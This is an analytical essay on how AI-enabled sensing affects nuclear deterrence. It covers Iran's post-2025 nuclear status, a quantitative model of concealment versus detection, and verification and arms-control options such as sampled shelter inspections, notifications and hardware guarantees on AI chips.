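| Have leaders decided to build a bomb? | US intelligence thought not; Israel was more alarmed | Still disputed |

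The attack kept inspectors from learning more about the fourth plant. Iran declared it to the IAEA on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

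The United States went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. President Trump said days later that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. But his intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, wrote in Senate testimony in March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes (Time, 2026). She added in person that Iran still intended to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026). Her two statements could both be true, because a state can intend to rebuild and not have started.

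AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a June memorandum between the United States and Iran under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. Each government soon accused the other of breaking it. In July, Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Iran's new supreme leader was far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father had been. The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, since officials told the Times that much of their intelligence about his views predated the war. He has not appeared in public since an Israeli strike wounded him on the first day of the war.

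Ynet also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had gathered centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, inside a fortified complex called Pickaxe Mountain, and that Israel had tracked the move. AI can help monitor roads and tunnel entrances, but it can't count the centrifuges running inside the mountain or weigh uranium in a sealed container.

Reports also differ on whether anyone has struck nuclear sites since 2025. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) states that strikes in the current war have hit some, while the November Reuters story mentions no major strikes on them since the 12-day campaign.

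Iran's uncertain status has not protected it. Israel's rivals hesitate to attack because they believe it already has nuclear weapons. Iran's enemies believed it had none yet but might soon, which gave them a reason to attack quickly. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s.

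Iran now refuses inspections, saying nobody can guarantee that the information won't be used to guide further attacks. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described, though it is also a convenient excuse for a government that may be hiding uranium. The four Western powers that pressed Iran in November accused it of stonewalling. Uncertainty is now greater than before the strikes, so Iran's enemies must guess whether another attack would be too early or too late.

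### A model of hiding and finding

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) use a quantitative model to ask whether AI will help states build weapons in secret faster than it helps others detect them. AI could replace some of the experts a weapons programme needs, and with 3D printing it might help a state make parts it would otherwise have to import. But it could also find suspicious patterns in satellite images and trade records.

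1. An index of concealment, P, starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve toward 120. After t years it is 120/(1 + 5e^(−gt)). The growth rate g is 0.23 if AI progress is limited, 0.33 if it is disruptive and 1.19 if it is transformative.
2. An index of detection, D, starts at 50 and rises in steps, by 5 in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. In a "moonshot" programme it rises by 12, 10 and 10 in years 1, 3 and 6.
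3. The chance of detecting a secret programme is 0.10 + 0.90/(1 + e^(0.4(P − D))). It is 55 percent when the indices are equal and never falls below 10 percent. The moonshot raises the 0.4 to 0.6.
4. Somewhere in the world, a state starts a secret programme once every 20 years on average. In a second version, more states are tempted when concealment is far ahead, and the rate can rise to one every five years.

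The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Almost all of this depends on when concealment overtakes detection. Each year after that adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, to the expected number of undetected programmes. With limited AI, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years add about 0.17 expected programmes, or a 16 percent chance of at least one. With transformative AI, it does so after about one year. The moonshot delays that by only about four months, so it hardly helps unless more states are tempted.

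Allison and Herzog say the model is a way to structure the problem, not a prediction. The indices have no units, and the authors chose the starting values because they seemed plausible. They leave out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, which usually decide whether a state wants the bomb. They support the rate of one attempt every 20 years partly with the secret programmes uncovered since 1991, but that count can't include any that stayed secret.

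Some of the paper's numbers also fit together poorly. The 0.4 in the detection formula was chosen to match the IAEA's goal of catching about 90 percent of significant diversions of nuclear material, yet at the starting gap of 30 points, the formula gives a chance of detection above 99.99 percent. The paper also states that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the expected number of undetected programmes in the fastest scenarios, but its formula gives a drop of only about 6 percent.

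The model's most doubtful assumption may be that detection can only improve. In Iran, detection got much worse in June 2025 because inspectors lost access during a war, even though no sensor had failed and no new technology had helped Iran hide. The model doesn't allow for a war to have that effect.

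## Which measures could limit the danger?

Iran says it refuses inspections partly because the results could guide the next attack. Any state that tries to reassure a rival faces a similar difficulty, but most can do more than refuse. They can make their forces harder to destroy or agree with rivals on limits. These measures can be compared by which kind of exposure each one addresses, whether a rival could verify it, and what drawbacks it has.

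Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty, set out many of the options in *The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021). She expected sensors and AI to expose mobile missiles and submarines within 20 to 25 years. She thought the main nuclear powers would keep pace with one another, so their forces would become exposed at about the same time. Stefanick's study of undersea sensors gives less reason to worry about submarines. But new basing and new treaties take years, so her options are useful even if she is wrong about the date.

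Gottemoeller allows that exposing each side's arsenal equally might be stabilizing. This seems doubtful, because exposed arsenals, unlike exposed societies, give each side a reason to fire first. She recognizes this pressure, since she expects the exposed forces would all have to stand on high alert.

### Steps a state can take alone

| Step | Exposure it addresses | Can a rival verify it? | Main cost |
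|---|---|---|---|
| More launchers, shelters or covered roads | Satellites finding launchers on land | It can count shelters, but not see which are occupied | Construction, and a rival may suspect preparations for war |
| Quieter submarines, with better protection | Sonar, and trailing from port | Barely | Years of work on a new class, and escorts tied down as guards |
| Decoys | Any sensor they can fool | No, because verification would defeat them | They spoil the counts that arms control needs |
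| Backup command links | Attacks on headquarters and communications | Partly, if it can see the antennas | Money, and more equipment to guard |
| Not tracking a rival's retaliatory forces | The rival's exposure | Only where the rival has sensors of its own | Lost options in a conventional war |

Command links get less attention than hiding places, but a crew that never receives an order may be unable to retaliate. Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of cutting any one link. A government with a single link could reach its crews 70 percent of the time, and one with three independent links about 97 percent of the time. The second government has less reason to launch on warning or to let officers fire on their own authority, which benefits its rival even if the rival cannot inspect the links.

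Hiding missiles can make them harder to command. Gottemoeller points out that sending a launch order to a submerged submarine is much harder than sending one to a missile unit on land, so a state that moves its missiles to sea to escape satellites has to put more work into its communication links. She also lists interference with an adversary's command systems as a possible way to defend a nuclear force. Such interference might save some missiles in a war, but a rival that suspected it would have another reason to fire early.

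### Why restraint is hard

A stronger state could choose not to track its rival's missile submarines or map where the rival hides its launchers. This would directly address the rival's fear and require almost no spending.

However, the same sensors are used in conventional war. An American attack submarine waiting outside a Chinese port can follow a missile submarine, but also the attack submarines that would threaten American carriers. On land, Gottemoeller notes that some experts see states mixing their nuclear and conventional forces, especially accurate missiles that come in both versions. An officer searching for conventional missiles aimed at an air base will therefore find nuclear ones as well. No commander would want to stop that search to reassure the other side about its nuclear missiles.

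A rival also can't confirm that nobody is searching for its launchers. A government could set its software to discard every image of a nuclear launcher, but could reverse that setting in a minute.

Restraint is more believable when the rival can check it with its own equipment. Russia and China are building seabed sensors near their coasts, so they might be able to tell whether American submarines had stayed away. Keeping American missile submarines far from a rival's coast might help even more, because their missiles would take longer to arrive. But the navy could not prove that a submarine was far away without revealing where it was.

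### Sanctuaries, sensor limits and notifications

Gottemoeller outlines three kinds of agreement. Nuclear states could declare each other's retaliatory forces off limits as targets. They could make those forces more predictable through information exchanges, secure links between leaders, and talks about how to keep the forces survivable. They could also limit technologies and weapons.

A promise not to target submarines would be easier to check if it barred both sides from hunting in particular waters. But if one side broke the agreement, submarines in a small sanctuary would be easier to find. In a sanctuary a tenth as large as the bastion in Stefanick's model, the same ten attack submarines could complete a sweep in about six days instead of 63, and their chance of finding all five missile submarines within 30 days would rise from under 1 percent to about 96 percent. A small sanctuary would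 therefore work only if the missile submarines were free to leave it.

Sanctuaries where hunting submarines is banned would help Russia and China most, because they already keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home. American submarines patrol a much larger area and need the protection less. A sanctuary would also shelter any conventional warships inside it, which the US Navy would be reluctant to accept.

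Limits on sensors would mostly protect land-based launchers. Governments can track satellites, so they could verify a cap on the number that carry radar. But the cap would have to cover commercial and allied satellites, and one side might hide radar in a communications network. Software can't be counted from outside. Gottemoeller calls the history of technology control discouraging and says that simple limits on hardware won't be enough. Governments also use the same satellites to count silos and get warning of invasions, so a cap could remove useful transparency along with the dangerous kind.

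Notifications are much cheaper. A government could announce that 30 launchers will leave their garrisons on Monday and return on Friday, without saying where they will go. Revealing intentions while hiding locations is usually the safer combination. The rival can check the dates by satellite. An aggressor could use a false notice as cover, so governments might also limit the size of such exercises and avoid holding them during a crisis. Notification has lasted longer than most arms control. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Russia and the United States were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches in November 2025 under a 1988 agreement.

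### What governments have agreed by late 2026

The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a September proposal to build on the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. One worry is that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave a government only minutes to respond. Also in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

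After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account doesn't single out nuclear weapons. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

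Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint statement that day, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In it, they repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they don't mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the leaders set no time frame and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller. The five established nuclear powers have held a regular dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, as the Arms Control Association points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

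A pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions limits one dangerous response to exposure, automated retaliation, but it doesn't make missiles harder to find. A state gives up little by making the pledge, but a rival can't inspect the launch software to verify it. An officer with six minutes to decide could also meet the requirement by approving whatever the computer recommends.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it easy to disavow AI launch decisions but haven't formally renounced them. It still presents agreements on AI as fairly promising, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly and an agreement made now could cover systems that will keep changing for years.

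### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had required both sides to exchange data and notifications and to admit inspectors. At bases with deployed weapons, inspectors could count the missiles or bombers and then check the number of warheads on one of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

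Much of this had stopped earlier. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded in kind. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but later turned it down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for arms control that includes China. As of December, no negotiations were under way.

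The years without inspections were a rough test of outside observation. The State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of that year. American intelligence could rule out a large build-up but couldn't count warheads exactly. That uncertainty matters more now because, as Morić and Korda warn, each country could add hundreds of warheads to missiles it already has.

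One proposal is for the two countries to return to the treaty's limits and data exchanges, using satellites instead of inspectors. Each side would cooperate with the other's satellite monitoring.

1. Each side declares its deployed launchers and warheads, and could paint codes on mobile launchers and bombers that satellites can read.
2. The other side picks a silo, or a submarine in port, and names a time.
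3. The crew opens the door or hatch as a satellite passes over, with shrouds covering parts the agreement doesn't concern.
4. To count warheads, the crew exposes the cones on top of the missile. A satellite can't tell a real warhead from a dummy, so this gives only an upper limit. Alternatively, the two sides could agree to count a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile.

AI would sort the images. In one demonstration on radar pictures of a Russian air base, software detected and classified the aircraft, and compared successive pictures to identify what had moved. Commercial images can be shown to anyone without revealing what secret satellites can do, but they can be hard to interpret. In one picture of a submarine's open missile tubes, Morić and Korda couldn't tell whether five bumps were loaded missile canisters or water seals.

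Relying mainly on satellites has a precedent. The US Senate never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979, but the United States and the Soviet Union observed its provisions until 1986 without on-site inspections. The method suits silos, which are already easy to find. It is riskier for mobile launchers, because Morić and Korda also want states to share locations.

### Confirming numbers without revealing locations

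Schelling's idea of inspecting only a sample, combined with delayed disclosure, could let a rival check how many launchers a state has without learning where they are.

Suppose a state has promised to keep only 100 launchers and hides them among 200 shelters. Its rival knows where the shelters are but not which ones hold launchers.

1. The state lists whether each shelter is occupied and gives the rival the list in encrypted form, with a separate key for each entry.
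2. The rival picks some shelters at random.
3. The state hands over the keys to those entries and opens the shelters' roofs for a satellite, too quickly for any launcher to slip away.
4. The launchers move to new shelters, also chosen at random.
5. The state hands over the remaining keys. The rival can now confirm that the old list contained exactly 100 launchers, but the list no longer shows where they are.

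The encryption stops the state from changing its list after it learns which shelters the rival has picked. The table gives the chance of catching at least one launcher if the state hides 20 extra launchers in shelters it has listed as empty. The last column is for an honest state and shows how many warheads an attacker would need, at one per shelter, if it struck before the launchers moved.

| Shelters opened | Chance of catching the cheating | Warheads needed, on average |
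|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 |
| 10 | 66% | 195 |
| 20 | 89% | 190 |
| 50 | 99.8% | 175 |
| 200 | 100% | 100 |

Opening 50 shelters makes detection nearly certain and briefly reduces the state's protection by an eighth. Opening every shelter would reduce it by half. The encryption has to hold only until the launchers move, so a weakness that takes a rival months to exploit would do little harm.

The scheme has gaps. If a state hides only two extra launchers, the chance of detecting them by inspecting 50 shelters falls to 44 percent, although two extra launchers hardly matter when the limit is 100. Inspectors would also miss any launchers hidden outside the 200 shelters. Satellites could help by watching the factories, since Morić and Korda note that states assemble launchers in a small number of well-known buildings. The scheme fails if the rival can watch every road continuously, because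 it can then follow the launchers to their new shelters. A small state would also need many more shelters than launchers, because an attacker could destroy 10 launchers hidden among 20 shelters by striking all 20.

### Delaying commercial images

Delaying the release of commercial satellite imagery protects moving targets more than fixed ones. A ship travelling at 30 km/h can be almost 2,900 km away after four days, the length of the first delay that Planet Labs imposed during the Iran war. But a two-week-old picture of a runway or a barracks is nearly as useful for aiming a missile as a new one.

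Delays also don't affect a government's own satellites, so they can't protect a nuclear force from the United States, China or Russia. A rival could try to buy a recent picture to check whether a company was complying. Delays could do a lot of harm, because newspapers would lose early warning of build-ups like Russia's before 2022, and there would be less evidence for verification by commercial satellite. A narrower rule might delay only pictures of the areas where mobile launchers patrol and allow pictures of silo fields and factories to be released at once, but it would show roughly where the patrol areas are.

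### Guarantees built into AI chips

Some of the danger comes from research that can't be seen in photographs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest sealing a second processor in a tamper-resistant case with each AI chip. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block some computations. Two rivals who don't trust each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would work only if both processors agreed.

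Aarne and Petrie discuss using such chips for what they call a sovereignty guarantee, which could include a promise that a state's AI work won't undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. A ban on a known technology, such as advanced missile defence, might be fairly easy to verify, even without special chips. It would be much harder to rule out a method of finding submarines that nobody has thought of yet, because outsiders would have to monitor the country's entire research effort. They think this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems running on these chips eventually do most of the research.

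They describe much of this as speculative. A state could stop providing verification at any moment, and rules enforced by the chip would require a program that recognises dangerous computations. They point out that the danger often depends on what people do with a result. Software that picks out fuel trucks in a radar image would be hard to distinguish from software that picks out missile launchers.

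The guarantee also seems poorly suited to detection software, which may need little computing power. The Missouri network that found Chinese air-defence sites was trained on fewer than 100 pictures of them, and Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably escape their system. The chips look more useful against the threat Pimpale describes, in which a country with a large lead in AI designs a whole surveillance network in a few years. That would take a great deal of computing, which is harder to hide.

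### Would the leading side agree?

The country ahead in sensors and AI may prefer to keep its advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to offer at most a narrow promise about nuclear deterrents, while states that are behind would want a limit on the overall gap. A state that accepted the narrow promise might be too weak to enforce it by the time a new threat appeared.

The usual reply is that a frightened rival makes the leader less safe. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* warns that perceived vulnerability can be as destabilizing as actual vulnerability.

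Suppose the leader could destroy 95 percent of a rival's 50 missiles by striking first. In a war that was about to go nuclear anyway, this would stop an average of 47.5 missiles from landing. Suppose also that fear of such a strike leads the rival to adopt launch on warning, which adds a 0.2 percent chance each year that it fires all 50 by mistake. The ability to strike first then reduces the expected number of missiles that hit the leader only if the chance of such a war is above about 0.21 percent a year. The true threshold is higher, because a rival that launches on warning might fire its missiles before the strike arrived.

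A state that is ahead and thinks war is likely could accept this calculation and still keep its advantage. It might also want the advantage for bargaining, or believe that it could disarm its rival before the rival adapted. The case for limits is more persuasive if the lead will be short. Gottemoeller expects the American lead in satellite sensing to be brief, with China close behind. If she is right, the United States could get more in return for limits now than after China catches up. She also urges the United States not to fall behind in the technology.
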